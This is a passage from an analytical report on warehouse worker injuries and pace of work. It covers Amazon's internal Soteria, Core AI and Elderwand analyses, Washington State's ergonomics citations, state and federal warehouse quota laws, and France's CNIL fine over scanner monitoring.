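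The same team also predicted that cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reports by 25%. At the previous estimate of 15% per 15 hours, losing 14 hours should raise them by only about 16%, so the two estimates are consistent only if the first hours of time off reduce reports more than later ones. Both estimates also cover only reported injuries. Someone with hours to spare can go home and rest a sore shoulder without reporting it, so time off may reduce reports by more than it reduces harm.

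The team recommended that Amazon keep the pause while research continued and test more generous time off. Leaders refused both. According to a Soteria report from August 2020, they wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. The team then proposed warning only the slowest 3% of workers, which matches the rule Amazon adopted that October and later dropped.

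### From fewer injuries to more picks

After the refusal, the team worked on a different problem. The August 2020 report describes a search for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. In the notation of an optimiser, that is

maximise r

subject to I(r, x) ≤ I₀

where r is the number of items a worker handles per hour, x stands for policies such as staffing and time off, I is the predicted likelihood of injury and I₀ is the threshold. Injury had been the quantity to reduce, and it became a constraint.

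How well an injury limit protects workers depends on where it is set. For pickers, the team looked for the highest rate that would not increase injuries, which set the limit, I₀, at the current level. The calculation includes no benefit from reducing injuries further, so if longer breaks make the work safer, the optimiser raises the rate until injuries return to the old level.

The model produced a rate of 341 items an hour for pickers in robotic warehouses, up from 282. To hold injuries steady at that speed, Amazon would have had to fill every position, a 26% increase in headcount, and increase unpaid time off more than sevenfold. It would also have had to issue many more warnings. The same report links warnings to injuries, so this recommendation contradicts one of the model's main findings, which is a reason to doubt the model. The team ran the same exercise for packers and found the required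 changes infeasible in three common packing jobs. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted any of these higher rates.

### The job-rotation pilot and the shelf gap

Soteria also included a small field test. Between April and June 2021, pickers at one warehouse in Washington State spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. MSDs among them fell by half. Their average picking rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it had risen above its starting point.

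A field test like this is better evidence than a comparison of fast and slow workers, because Amazon changed the job itself. But a single warehouse has few MSDs in three months, so the 50% fall could partly be luck. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of workload, because rotation changes which muscles a person uses as well. The recovery in speed suggests that a safer schedule need not reduce output for long. Amazon considered extending the pilot to eight more sites in 2022. It has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee found nothing connecting that rotation with the pilot.

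Robots bring shelves to pickers and stowers, often one straight after another. The team's last major proposal was to add a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before the next shelf arrived, which would give workers many brief rests and reduce repetitions.

Gaps between shelves could have greatly reduced output. In an invented example, a picker who takes three items from each shelf at 12 seconds an item picks 300 an hour. A 10-second gap after each shelf reduces this to about 235, and a 15-second gap to about 212. The real loss would depend on how many items each shelf supplies and how long pickers already wait between shelves, but a fall of a fifth or more in output per picker would explain why Amazon wanted a second opinion.

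### Core AI's rebuttal

In April 2022, Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety, asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and applied scientists, to audit Soteria. That July, after the Soteria team presented the shelf gap, leadership also asked Core AI to analyze the data independently.

Core AI found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injury. Faster workers had fewer injuries, and people who averaged 250 items an hour had an injury rate nearly half that of people who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers had less intrinsic skill and more "frailty", which it defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury.

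The committee took this as an attempt to blame workers for their injuries. "Frailty" is also a standard term in the statistics of illness and survival for differences in risk between people that the data do not explain. Core AI's definition is close to that usage, and people plausibly do differ in this way. But such differences may not account for the pattern, and two other explanations fit it as well.

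One is confounding, in which something else affects both speed and injury. Suppose that new workers are slower and also get hurt more often, and that going faster raises everyone's risk by half:

| Injuries per 100 workers a year (invented) | At 200 items an hour | At 300 items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| New workers | 10 | 15 |
| Experienced workers | 4 | 6 |
| Share of workers who are new | 80% | 20% |
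| All workers together | 8.8 | 7.8 |

Speed harms both experienced and inexperienced workers, yet faster workers as a whole have fewer injuries because most of them are experienced. An analyst can correct for experience if the data include it. Workers injured by the pace may also quit, leaving the sturdier ones among the fast workers, and this is harder to correct for.

The other explanation is reverse causation. A worker in Pennsylvania told the committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour and, months after a shoulder injury, could manage only 55. In a data set he would appear as a slow worker with an injury, although the injury made him slow.

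Core AI acknowledged that it could not rule this out. Its data did not follow individuals over time, so it compared each worker's speed with injuries reported on the same day. It noted that some people might report an injury only after slowing down. It also had no data on expected rates, and wrote that workers with high targets might rush and hurt themselves more often per item handled. The lack of data on targets matters because the dispute over Amazon's rules is mainly about the pressure they create, which a study of actual speed alone cannot measure.

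### Amazon's case against Soteria

Soteria has similar weaknesses. Amazon calls it analytically unsound and says the company never used it. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified in October 2023 that the Soteria team had failed to control for confounding factors, and he disputed its conclusion that the pause in speed discipline had reduced injuries.

The timing supports him to some extent. Amazon changed its monitoring, its time-off rules and its warnings within a few weeks, during a pandemic that also changed what customers bought and who came to work. With so many changes at once, it is hard for a model to separate their effects. The doubled risk after a warning has the same defect as Core AI's result, because an aching back can slow a worker down and bring on a warning before the worker reports the injury. Amazon's ergonomists did not take part in the project. Soteria's finding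 on warnings is a good reason to run an experiment, but it is too weak to support a firm conclusion on its own.

The committee points out that Nichols joined Amazon almost two years after Soteria began and knew its early work only from documents. It also notes that leaders turned down the first recommendations in 2020 because of productivity, long before anyone raised doubts about the method. This is a fair criticism of how Amazon made the decision, but it has no bearing on whether the finding was true. The committee's stronger point is that Core AI assessed only the shelf gap, so its report does not refute Soteria's findings on warnings or time off.

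In a third Amazon analysis, from 2022, the company's Business Intelligence team compared productivity and injuries from January 2017 to April 2022. The team found a strong correlation in robotic warehouses that ship small items, but a weak one or none in several other kinds of building. An Amazon witness later called the analysis unreliable because it did not account for time or for how long people had worked there.

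The shelf-gap pilot could have done much to settle whether speed causes injury. The robots would have set the slower pace, so a worker's health or skill could not have determined who worked slowly. Core AI recommended against the pilot, and Amazon dropped it. Core AI instead proposed testing measures that would not "substantially" impair productivity, and considered more paid breaks. Amazon eventually tested more frequent safety meetings, in which workers watch short videos about posture, food or mindfulness. New employees attended every two weeks instead of monthly, and Amazon concluded that their recordable MSDs fell. Several workers told the committee that nobody could follow the lifting advice in the videos and still meet their required rate.

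### Project Elderwand and the limit of 1,940 picks

Around 2021, another team, Project Elderwand, estimated how many picks a worker in a robotic warehouse could make before the accumulated compression of the lower spine reached a recommended limit. The estimate was between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The higher figure is about 216 an hour over nine working hours. Pickers actually averaged 2,398 a shift, or 266 an hour, and in some buildings they exceeded 3,000 a shift. Soteria's target of 341 an hour was more than 50% above Elderwand's higher figure.

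The team estimated that a cap of 1,940 picks would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs) by 19.1%. The Senate HELP Committee repeats this number, but the arithmetic behind it is doubtful, because 19.1% is also the reduction in picks, from 2,398 to 1,940.

The report also gives the same 19.1% as the amount by which average picking exceeds the limit, but the excess is 23.6% of the limit. For the lower limit of 1,690, the report's 41.8% is calculated as a percentage of the limit, so the report seems to mix two ways of calculating a percentage.

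The report also states that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 items, which suggests a much smaller effect. If those are relative increases, removing 458 picks lowers the risk by only 3% to 4%. A 19.1% reduction would require each 100 picks to add about 4% to the risk. The figures could agree if 0.7 and 0.9 were percentage points, but then roughly one picker in five would have to be injured before the cut, far above Amazon's recordable rate. The 19.1% seems to come from assuming that risk is proportional to picks, while the 3% to 4% looks more like an estimate from injury data.

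The difference affects whether a cap is worth having. To pick the same number of items under a cap of 1,940, Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts. If risk is proportional to picks, the same number of injuries is spread over more people, so each picker is safer. If each picker's risk falls by only 4%, total injuries rise by almost a fifth.

Neither calculation fits the reasoning behind a limit, which is that a back can recover overnight from a moderate load but not from an excessive one. If that is right, staying under the limit helps more than any straight-line estimate predicts, and spreading the work reduces injuries. Only a trial that measured injuries could have shown which account is closer to the truth.

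The Elderwand team proposed enforcing the cap with software. Amazon's existing Mind & Body Moments program offers workers a 30-second pause every hour to stretch or breathe. The new version would stop sending work to anyone ahead of the 1,940 pace until they took a break. The team planned to start with a "pre-pilot" to check for disruption to operations, using a sample it knew was too small to measure any effect on MSDs.

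Amazon did not adopt the cap. Its lawyers told the committee that the pre-pilot had shown the tool to be ineffective, citing a witness who had explained that the software checked each worker's pace only from time to time and could not hold people to the limit. Amazon later wrote that the project tested whether forced breaks affected MSDs and that "the intervention was ineffective." The testimony supports only the claim that this tool failed to enforce the cap. Whether an enforced cap would have reduced injuries remained untested. Amazon could have lowered its expected rates instead, since the targets pickers reported to the committee were all far above Elderwand's limit.

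Amazon chose other measures. Its software now directs workers to pick and stow more items between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which Amazon says cut the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. The software thus accounts for physical strain, at least when choosing shelf positions. This makes each pick easier but does not change the number of picks. Amazon also kept the voluntary 30-second pauses and had approved them for more than 450 sites by 2021, although, according to an internal document, they had not reduced recordable MSDs.

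### Washington State's citations

Washington State's workplace safety agency, the Department of Labor and Industries (L&I), cited Amazon four times for ergonomic hazards between May 2021 and March 2022, twice at a warehouse in DuPont and once each in Sumner and Kent. The first three citations each carried a $7,000 fine, according to trial material that the Strategic Organizing Center collected. L&I classed the Kent violation as wilful, its most serious category, and fined Amazon $60,000. The fines were trivial for Amazon, but the orders to reduce the hazards, including the pace of work, were significant.

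The Washington Department of Labor and Industries (L&I) relied partly on Amazon's own ergonomics programme in its first citation, *Citation and Notice of Assessment* (2021), and argued that parts of the programme would have reduced the risk if the company had carried them out. L&I gathered more evidence at Kent, where investigators used video cameras and electronic monitors to record how more than 50 workers bent, reached and lifted in 12 tasks. They found hazards in almost all of the tasks. About 40% of the workers surveyed had felt pain in the previous week, and two-thirds of those had taken medication for it.

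Amazon at first refused the monitors. The Washington Department of Labor and Industries says in a filing from the case that it obtained a court order before its final visit in January 2022. The state's outside experts, doctors and ergonomists from the University of California, San Francisco, inspected the building that month, according to *Declaration of Drs. Harrison Rempel Adamson in Amazon v Sacks* (Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson, 2023).

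Amazon appealed all four citations and went to federal court to avoid making changes during the appeals. A judge rejected its claim in March 2023, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023).

The months-long trial on the citations themselves began in July 2023 before Stephen Pfeifer, a judge at the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals. In July 2024, Pfeifer dismissed all four citations. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that he found Amazon's safety programme robust and L&I "unpersuasive" in linking the high injury rates to particular jobs. According to Amazon, he also heard testimony about Soteria's flaws and ruled that the state had not established that the pace was hazardous.

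The ruling is the strongest evidence on Amazon's side. Pfeifer heard ergonomists, employees and economists from both parties, whereas the Senate staff relied on documents and interviews that only one side had much interest in providing. But he was deciding only whether L&I had met its burden of proof for three buildings. The state had high injury rates and measurements of hazardous movements, but it also had to show that the movements caused the injuries in specific jobs. Amazon's analysts had also found this difficult, despite having far more data.

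According to the Bend Bulletin, L&I asked the full board to review the decision, arguing that injury levels in its earlier cases had been far below Amazon's. The board refused in October 2024 without giving reasons. L&I then said it would appeal to the state's superior court, which can try the case again on the evidence from the first trial.

During the 2023 trial, L&I cited Amazon over a warehouse in Spokane and again alleged a wilful violation. In The Columbian's *Amazon fined again by WA safety regulators over Spokane warehouse work*, an Amazon spokesperson called this "categorically false", saying that L&I was relying on earlier citations that Amazon had contested and that the company would appeal. One of Amazon's Spokane warehouses had 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, the highest rate in its American network. L&I separately cited Amazon over the pace of delivery drivers' work.

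### The federal cases and New York

In early 2023, the federal regulator OSHA also cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards at warehouses in several states. According to the Senate HELP Committee, OSHA recommended fewer repetitions and longer or more frequent breaks. Soteria and Elderwand had proposed much the same remedies. Amazon contested the citations.

In December 2024, the Department of Labor announced a company-wide settlement of the federal ergonomics cases. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to maintain ergonomic measures at its American warehouses. The settlement avoided a trial in which the federal government would have had to prove what Washington State had failed to prove.

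The dispute has since moved to New York, where a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state's Department of Labor in October 2026 to investigate Amazon's warehouses, according to *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026) by the Teamsters, a union that is organising Amazon workers. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at one New York warehouse won a state investigation into it.

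## Laws on warehouse quotas: California and the states that followed

Seven states have passed warehouse quota laws since 2021. The laws require large operators to tell workers how fast they have to work, and forbid targets that leave no time for breaks or for working safely. Enforcing them does not require proof that the pace of work caused injuries in particular jobs. Washington State's case against Amazon failed because the state could not convince a judge of that link.

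### What California's AB 701 requires

The California Legislature passed the first state law on warehouse quotas, *Assembly Bill No. 701* (AB 701), in 2021. It took effect on 1 January 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Agency staff count toward these totals if the employer controls their pay, hours or conditions.

The law defines a quota as a work standard that requires an employee to work at a "specified productivity speed", complete a set number of tasks or handle a set amount of material, within a defined period no longer than a shift. A standard counts only if the employee risks "an adverse employment action" for falling short. This excludes anything that speeds people up without a threat of discipline, such as Amazon's on-screen games and leaderboards.

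The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks or items, the time allowed and the possible penalties. It may not punish a worker for missing a quota it has not disclosed.

AB 701 forbids any quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the restroom (including the walk there and back) or following safety law. It sets no maximum speed. Time workers spend complying with safety rules counts as productive time, so monitoring software may not record it as idle.

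The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas* interprets the ban broadly. A quota is unlawful if it requires constant productive activity, which rules out breaks, or if it is so high that anyone who takes the breaks will miss it.

That test is hard to apply because workers differ in speed and AB 701 does not specify whose speed counts. A stower who needs 12 seconds for each item has ten minutes an hour to spare under a quota of 250 items an hour, but only two under a quota of 290. A colleague who needs 13 seconds would miss the quota of 290 even by skipping every break, because that pace allows only about 277 items an hour. An inspector therefore needs to know both the quota and how long the work takes different workers.

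Under AB 701, workers who believe that a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for a written description of their quotas and their own speed data for the last 90 days. The employer has 21 days to reply, but an operator that does not monitor speed has no speed data to provide. If the employer takes action against a worker within 90 days of a complaint, or of the worker's first request for data that year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Workers can sue for a court order and recover their legal costs, but the law does not provide for damages.

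### The citations against Amazon

The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* describes the first year of enforcement. By December 2022, the office had received 168 reports of violations, some alleging more than one. Ninety-three reports alleged that a quota prevented compliance with safety rules, 87 that it prevented restroom use, 75 that it prevented meal breaks and 68 that the employer had not described the quota. Only two workers had filed retaliation complaints under the law. The office wrote to 1,105 employers that it thought the law might cover, and 361 replied. Investigators then visited 654 employers and issued 550 requests for documents.

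In June 2024, the commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, announced penalties of $5,901,700 against Amazon, by far the largest under the law. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) lists 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands between 20 October 2023 and 9 March 2024, at $100 each. KQED reported that nearly 3,000 workers were affected. That is about 20 violations per worker in 20 weeks, so the state seems to have fined Amazon roughly $100 a week for each worker who lacked a written quota.

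The violations were all failures to give written notice. The commissioner did not cite Amazon for working people too fast, although both warehouses had high injury rates. In 2023, Moreno Valley had 6.3 serious injuries per 100 workers and Redlands had 8.9, compared with a state warehouse average of 4.8, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024). Serious injuries are those that required the worker to take time off or move to restricted duties.

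Other employers mostly complied, according to García-Brower. Her office cited four of them, including a Sysco warehouse in Riverside and a Dollar General warehouse in Lebec, and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices because of its investigations. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon warehouses in Inland Empire are fined $6 million* (2024) gives a total of $7.8 million in penalties since September 2023, of which about $1.9 million was against employers other than Amazon.

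### Is a peer comparison a quota?

Amazon told the commissioner that it did not need to disclose quotas because it evaluates workers by comparing them with their peers. Its spokesperson, Maureen Lynch Vogel, said the company also considers order volume and staffing in its evaluations.

Two parts of the legal definition help Amazon. A quota has to involve a "specified" speed or quantity, and under a pure ranking rule nobody knows the cut-off until the period is over. The law also covers only standards for a period no longer than a shift, but Amazon says it judges people "over a long period of time". The state could answer that a target in items per hour is still an hourly standard even if the employer averages it over a week.

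The commissioner's main reply was that, under the law, workers have a quota if they must work at a certain speed or face discipline. Her department's guidance counts clearing a conveyor belt as a quota, although the belt sets the pace and nobody gives the worker a number. Carrie Stone, who works at Moreno Valley, said she didn't know the target when she was written up for missing her rate by 1%, a shortfall that a manager could only calculate from a number.

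The state has the better argument wherever Amazon disciplines workers for missing an expected rate, a practice the company described in its 2020 letter to senators. AB 701 would be harder to apply to a rule that only ranked workers without setting a target.

Amazon appealed and was still waiting for a hearing in June 2024, when Jefferson Public Radio reported that the appeals were likely to take years. No public ruling seems to have followed.

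### The other state laws

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon passed similar laws between 2022 and 2024. Connecticut and Rhode Island followed in 2026.

| State | In force | Smallest employer covered | Speed data a worker can request | Lawsuits by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2022 | 100 workers at one site or 1,000 in the state | Own, within 21 days | For a court order |
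| New York | June 2023 | 100 or 1,000 | Own and group, within 14 days | None |
| Minnesota | July 2023 | 250 or 1,000 | Own and group, within 4 business days | For damages and reinstatement |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | 250 or 1,000 | Own and group, within 10 days | For damages and penalties |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | 100 or 1,000 | Own and group, within 21 days | For a court order |

New York's governor signed the state's law at the end of 2022, and the legislature weakened it before it took effect. Fisher Phillips' *Weakened Warehouse Worker Protection Act Still Packs Punch* (2023), a law firm's guide for employers, lists the changes. The statewide threshold rose from 500 workers to 1,000, and a target now counts as a quota only if missing it can lead to discipline. Only workers who believe an employer disciplined them over a quota, or who gave up a break to meet one, can request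 data. One change helped workers by requiring employers to provide quota descriptions and speed data in the worker's main language.

New York's law carries civil and criminal penalties but gives workers no right to sue, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From ‘Unreasonable Quotas’ Goes Into Effect* (2023). Enforcement therefore depends on the state's labour department. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the department received 28 complaints in the first year, closed five without a citation and was still investigating the rest.

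The Minnesota Legislature's *Warehouse Distribution Worker Safety* goes further. It also treats a standard for idle time as a quota, so employers must disclose the limit on time off task as well as the rate. They must give notice at least one working day before raising a quota. When they discipline a worker for missing a quota, or dismiss one for any reason, they must give the worker their speed data for the last 90 days without waiting for a request. A worker facing a warning could then check the employer's figures immediately.

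Minnesota must also investigate any site or employer whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. In California the threshold is 50%, and the commissioner decides whether to investigate. Amazon's national warehouse injury rate in 2023 was 6.5, or 35% above the average of 4.8, which would meet Minnesota's threshold but not California's.

How these laws apply to a building depends heavily on its industry classification. Amazon reports its delivery stations as couriers. The average injury rate for couriers was 9.7, so a station in Minnesota would need a rate of about 12.6 to trigger an investigation. California's law does not list couriers among the industries it covers, so it may not apply to a courier depot.

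Washington's law took effect in mid-2024 and Oregon's in January 2025. According to Fisher Phillips' *Will Trend to Limit Warehouse Production Quotas Go National*, both have the same size thresholds as California's and similar rules on disclosure, breaks and retaliation. Ellen Saline, a policy manager at Washington's labour department, told Bloomberg Law that a standard "doesn't have to be called a quota" for the state's law to cover it.

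Connecticut answered Amazon's argument by defining a quota to include a system that ranks employees against one another. It is the first state to do so, according to Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues in *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*. The state also bans quotas that measure a worker's total output over less than a full workday and quotas based solely on ranking.

Under the ban on hourly quotas, an operator that now requires 250 items an hour could instead require 2,250 over nine working hours. The average speed would be the same, but a worker could make up for a slow morning in the afternoon. The ban on ranking would remove the moving cut-off, but Amazon could argue that its 2020 rule did not rest "solely" on ranking because a worker also had to miss a target, even though the company calculated that target from other workers' speeds.

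Connecticut workers have been able to request their data since 1 July 2026, and employers had to provide written quotas by 1 August. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the first requests may cover data from before the law took effect. Courts can impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation, rising to $3,000 for a third. Sarchet and colleagues observe that the statute does not specify whether the penalty applies per employee. At a warehouse with 1,000 workers, one missing notice could cost $1,000 or $1 million.

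Unlike Connecticut's law, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026) repeats California's definition almost word for word, so Amazon could raise the same objection there. But it requires employers to give two days' written notice of any new quota and bars them from disciplining anyone under it until those two days have passed.

### Does disclosure slow the pace?

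Whether workers can slow down once they know their quota depends on the rule behind it. In the invented warehouse used earlier to illustrate Amazon's ranking rule, 100 people work at speeds from 201 to 300 items an hour. Suppose the operator announces a fixed target of 226 and disciplines only people who miss it. The 74 people above the target can then slow down without risking discipline, while the 25 below it have to speed up. If everyone settled at exactly 226, the average speed would fall by about 10%. Real workers would rarely respond so uniformly, but people who know the target can at least stop speeding up once they reach it.

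A ranking rule gives workers no fixed speed to aim for, even if the operator announces the rule, because the cut-off changes with the group's performance. Group data may even increase competition by showing workers how close they are to the bottom. Disclosure is most likely to help where the target is fixed, and Amazon, the main company these laws were written for, says its targets are not fixed.

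Disclosure can also help workers challenge mistaken warnings, and regulators need to know a quota before they can judge whether it prevents breaks. Mindy Acevedo, a lawyer at the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, which helped with the California investigation, asked how anyone could trust that Amazon's quotas were safe if the company did not even provide the notices. But the California citations cover only the notices, not whether the quotas prevented breaks.

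Nobody appears to have published a comparison of injuries before and after any of these laws. The nearest evidence is from Minnesota, where workers at Amazon's Shakopee warehouse told the Star Tribune that the speed of work and the likelihood of injury were the same as before the law or worse. But federal data cited in the article, *Inside Amazon’s Shakopee warehouse, new state law puts spotlight on worker safety*, show that injuries causing time off work fell by 54% there between 2020 and 2024.

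That decline is weak evidence of the law's effect, because the law was in force for only the last year and a half of the period. Amazon's national off-work injury rate also fell by 54% over the same years, mostly in states without a quota law, and a rise in light-duty injuries offset most of that improvement. The workers' accounts are weak evidence in the other direction, because a few people who agreed to speak anonymously may not be typical.

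The effect of New York's law will also be hard to assess because the injury rate rose steeply beforehand and could fall back somewhat whatever the law did. The National Employment Law Project's *The Human Toll* (2024) reports that the state's warehouse injury rate rose from 3.6 per 100 workers in 2017 to 8.8 in 2022, the last full year before the law. It gives the final year's rise as 20%, but its own figures, 6.5 and 8.8, give 35%.

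Researchers could do a better study by comparing the same company's warehouses in states with and without a law, since the laws took effect in different years and OSHA publishes injury records for individual sites. They would also need to know whether the pace of work changed, and that information is scarce. California's legislature told the labor commissioner to report on quotas at warehouses with high injury rates. The commissioner reported that the data were not yet available, and the reporting requirement lapses on 1 January 2027.

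Some rules deal with the physical work directly. New York's Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, in force since June 2025, requires large operators to set up injury reduction programmes and have an ergonomist assess the risks (Holmes and Deker, *New York Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act Approved*). Bloomberg Government's *New York Offers Model on Amazon Warehouse Safety if Law Survives* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed with legislators to loosen the definition of a qualified expert, and that industry might challenge the law in court. Rozmysłowicz's *We're Not Robots* (2025) compares the American quota laws with recent Polish rules that limit how much physical labour an employee may do in a shift. Such a limit works like a constraint in an optimiser, because it applies no matter how many colleagues speed up.

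### Employers' objections

Employers' lawyers complain most about the definition of a quota. Aarti Chandan, who represents employers in Buffalo, told Bloomberg Law that written notice is "tricky" under a system like Amazon's because the expected level might change daily. Bill Wahoff, an Ohio lawyer who also represents employers, said that some performance expectations may not count as quotas at all. Emma Greenman, who sponsored Minnesota's law, thinks the text makes it clear enough that an employer with a performance standard has to tell workers what it is, give them their data and respect their other rights.

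Chandan's point has some force where targets change daily, but an employer that can calculate a new target every day can also send it to the worker's scanner. If giving notice is still too difficult, the employer can change the target less often, which would also slow the ratchet.

Amazon raised a similar objection in Minnesota, which fined it $10,500 in June 2024 after an inspection. Occupational Health & Safety's *Minnesota OSHA Cites Amazon for Ergonomic and Other Hazards* (2024) quotes the state's labour commissioner as saying that employers must inform workers of expectations that directly affect their safety. In Context's *Amazon and other U.S. companies in crosshairs on warehouse safety*, Amazon replied that the citation showed "a lack of understanding of how we measure performance". Minnesota's law has the stronger text, but its fine so far is less than 0.2% of California's.

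Wahoff also called these laws more intrusive than most workplace safety rules and said they create difficulties for companies that deliver on the same or the next day. The written notices probably cost little for a company that already calculates every worker's rate. The ban on quotas that prevent breaks could cost far more, because companies need more staff to fill the same number of orders at a lower rate. Supporters would reply that workers already bear the burden when they skip breaks.

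A company might also regard its speed data as a trade secret, since competitors could use the data to learn how productive a building is. The laws limit this risk by giving workers their own records and, in most states, only anonymous group figures. Amazon's claim to secrecy would be fairly weak, because its kiosks already show workers how they compare with colleagues and its games display leaderboards from other buildings.

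Mandel (2024), an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, argues in an essay on an earlier version of the federal bill that higher output need not mean more injuries. Since the early 1970s, American labour productivity has risen by about 140% while the rate of workplace injury and illness has fallen by 75%. Mandel acknowledges that much of this reflects the decline of dangerous factory jobs. Like Amazon's own record of faster deliveries and fewer injuries, the trend does not show what happens when the same person does the same job faster.

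### The federal bill

Senator Ed Markey introduced the current federal bill, the *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (S. 2613), in July 2025. It would cover employers with more than 200 workers across all their warehouses. Its definition of a quota includes "implied" targets, rankings and records of idle time, and does not depend on a threat of discipline. Employers would have to explain how they calculate each target and what surveillance they use to monitor it.

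The bill would also ban quotas that measure total output over less than a day. Employers could not discipline workers solely for ranking below colleagues or for falling short of their own past performance. They also could not base discipline on continuous tracking of idle time, which would rule out penalties like those in Amazon's time off task guideline. Quotas would have to follow accepted principles of work measurement, so a company could no longer defend a rate just by showing that most of its workers reach it.

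The bill also addresses the problems that regulators met in the injury cases. It would require OSHA to write a standard on the causes of musculoskeletal disorders, and a separate section covers correcting serious hazards while an employer contests a citation.

S. 2613 went to the Senate HELP Committee, and Congress has not passed it. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will control the committee's agenda in the next Congress. Passage is still far from certain, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and President Trump could veto the bill.

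## Scanner monitoring in France: the Amazon France Logistique case

The French case concerned what Amazon may record about its workers, whereas American quota laws govern what an operator may demand of them. In December 2023, the French data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million. Two years later, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the disputed monitoring was lawful but that Amazon had kept the data too long, and cut the fine to €15 million.

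The CNIL opened the case after press reports about the warehouses and also received complaints from employees. In November 2019, its inspectors visited the company's offices and its warehouses at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, which had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. The findings describe Amazon's practice at that time.

### What the scanners recorded

Workers in these warehouses use scanners that read barcodes and give them instructions. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the CNIL's decision, explains that Amazon separates "direct" tasks (receiving, stowing, picking and packing) from "indirect" ones, such as moving bins or training colleagues. The scanners track direct tasks closely and indirect ones only in part.

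Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the last hour, the working time and any interruptions. Amazon calculated 43 quality indicators from the scans, as well as measures of productivity and inactivity. It kept all of this data for 31 days, and supervisors could view it in raw form or as hourly, daily and weekly statistics.

Amazon sent workers an "awareness letter" if they accumulated too much idle time or if their weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. The letter opened a discussion about retraining, but the CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed.

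The 10% rule compares workers with their own past, whereas Amazon's American rule ranks them against colleagues. Suppose one worker handles 300 items an hour one week and 265 the next, while a colleague always handles 230. The first worker gets a letter and the colleague does not. A worker who slows by 9% a week also gets no letter, even after three weeks, when they are about 25% slower. Workers are not at greater risk of a letter when their colleagues speed up, but an unusually fast week raises the standard for their own next week.

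### The three disputed indicators

The dispute centred on three indicators. The CNIL's summary of its decision, *Employee monitoring* (2024) on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), defines them by the time between scans:

- "Stow machine gun" signals an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
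- "Latency under ten minutes" signals an interruption of between one and ten minutes. Amazon used it at the start and end of shifts and around breaks.

The "stow machine gun" indicator flagged workers for working too fast, while the idle time and latency indicators flagged them for stopping. Amazon tracked ordinary working speed separately, through its productivity statistics.

Amazon told the CNIL that the stow machine gun indicator helps teams notice when people store items too fast to inspect them or to adopt a good posture. The 1.25-second threshold suits checking for skipped inspections much better than checking for poor posture. One scan every 1.25 seconds is 2,880 an hour, while the fastest stowing rate that American workers reported to the Senate staff was 350 an hour, or about one item every ten seconds. A worker could twist and reach at that pace all day without triggering the indicator.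 It mostly catches two scans so close together that the worker probably skipped a step, and Amazon said such scans are statistically likely to mean a stock error or a safety risk.

Amazon described idle time as a way to find "continued and abnormal failure" in its supply chain. David Lewkowitz, the president of Amazon France Logistique, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Space Daily, that the company needed its management tools to handle tens of thousands of packages a day with precision. Amazon gave the CNIL a fuller list of causes for idle time: a technical problem, a worker who has not mastered the task and needs help, and excessive unauthorised breaks. Amazon was using the indicator to judge people as well as to find faults, since the last of these causes concerns the worker's conduct and accumulated idle time could lead to a letter.

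Amazon's public reply did not explain latency. The company told the CNIL that supervisors could not check in person whether thousands of workers were at their stations at the start of a shift or after a break.

### Lawful basis and data minimisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Under Article 6, a company needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Amazon relied on its "legitimate interests", a basis that does not require workers' consent. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for this basis in its guidance on AI systems. The interest must be legitimate, and the processing must be necessary for it and must not disproportionately harm people's rights and interests.

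Under Article 5, a company must also limit the data to what its purposes require, even when it has a lawful basis. This principle is called data minimisation. A warehouse might have good reason to time a worker's scans, for example, but not to keep every timestamp for a month. The company must be able to show that it complies.

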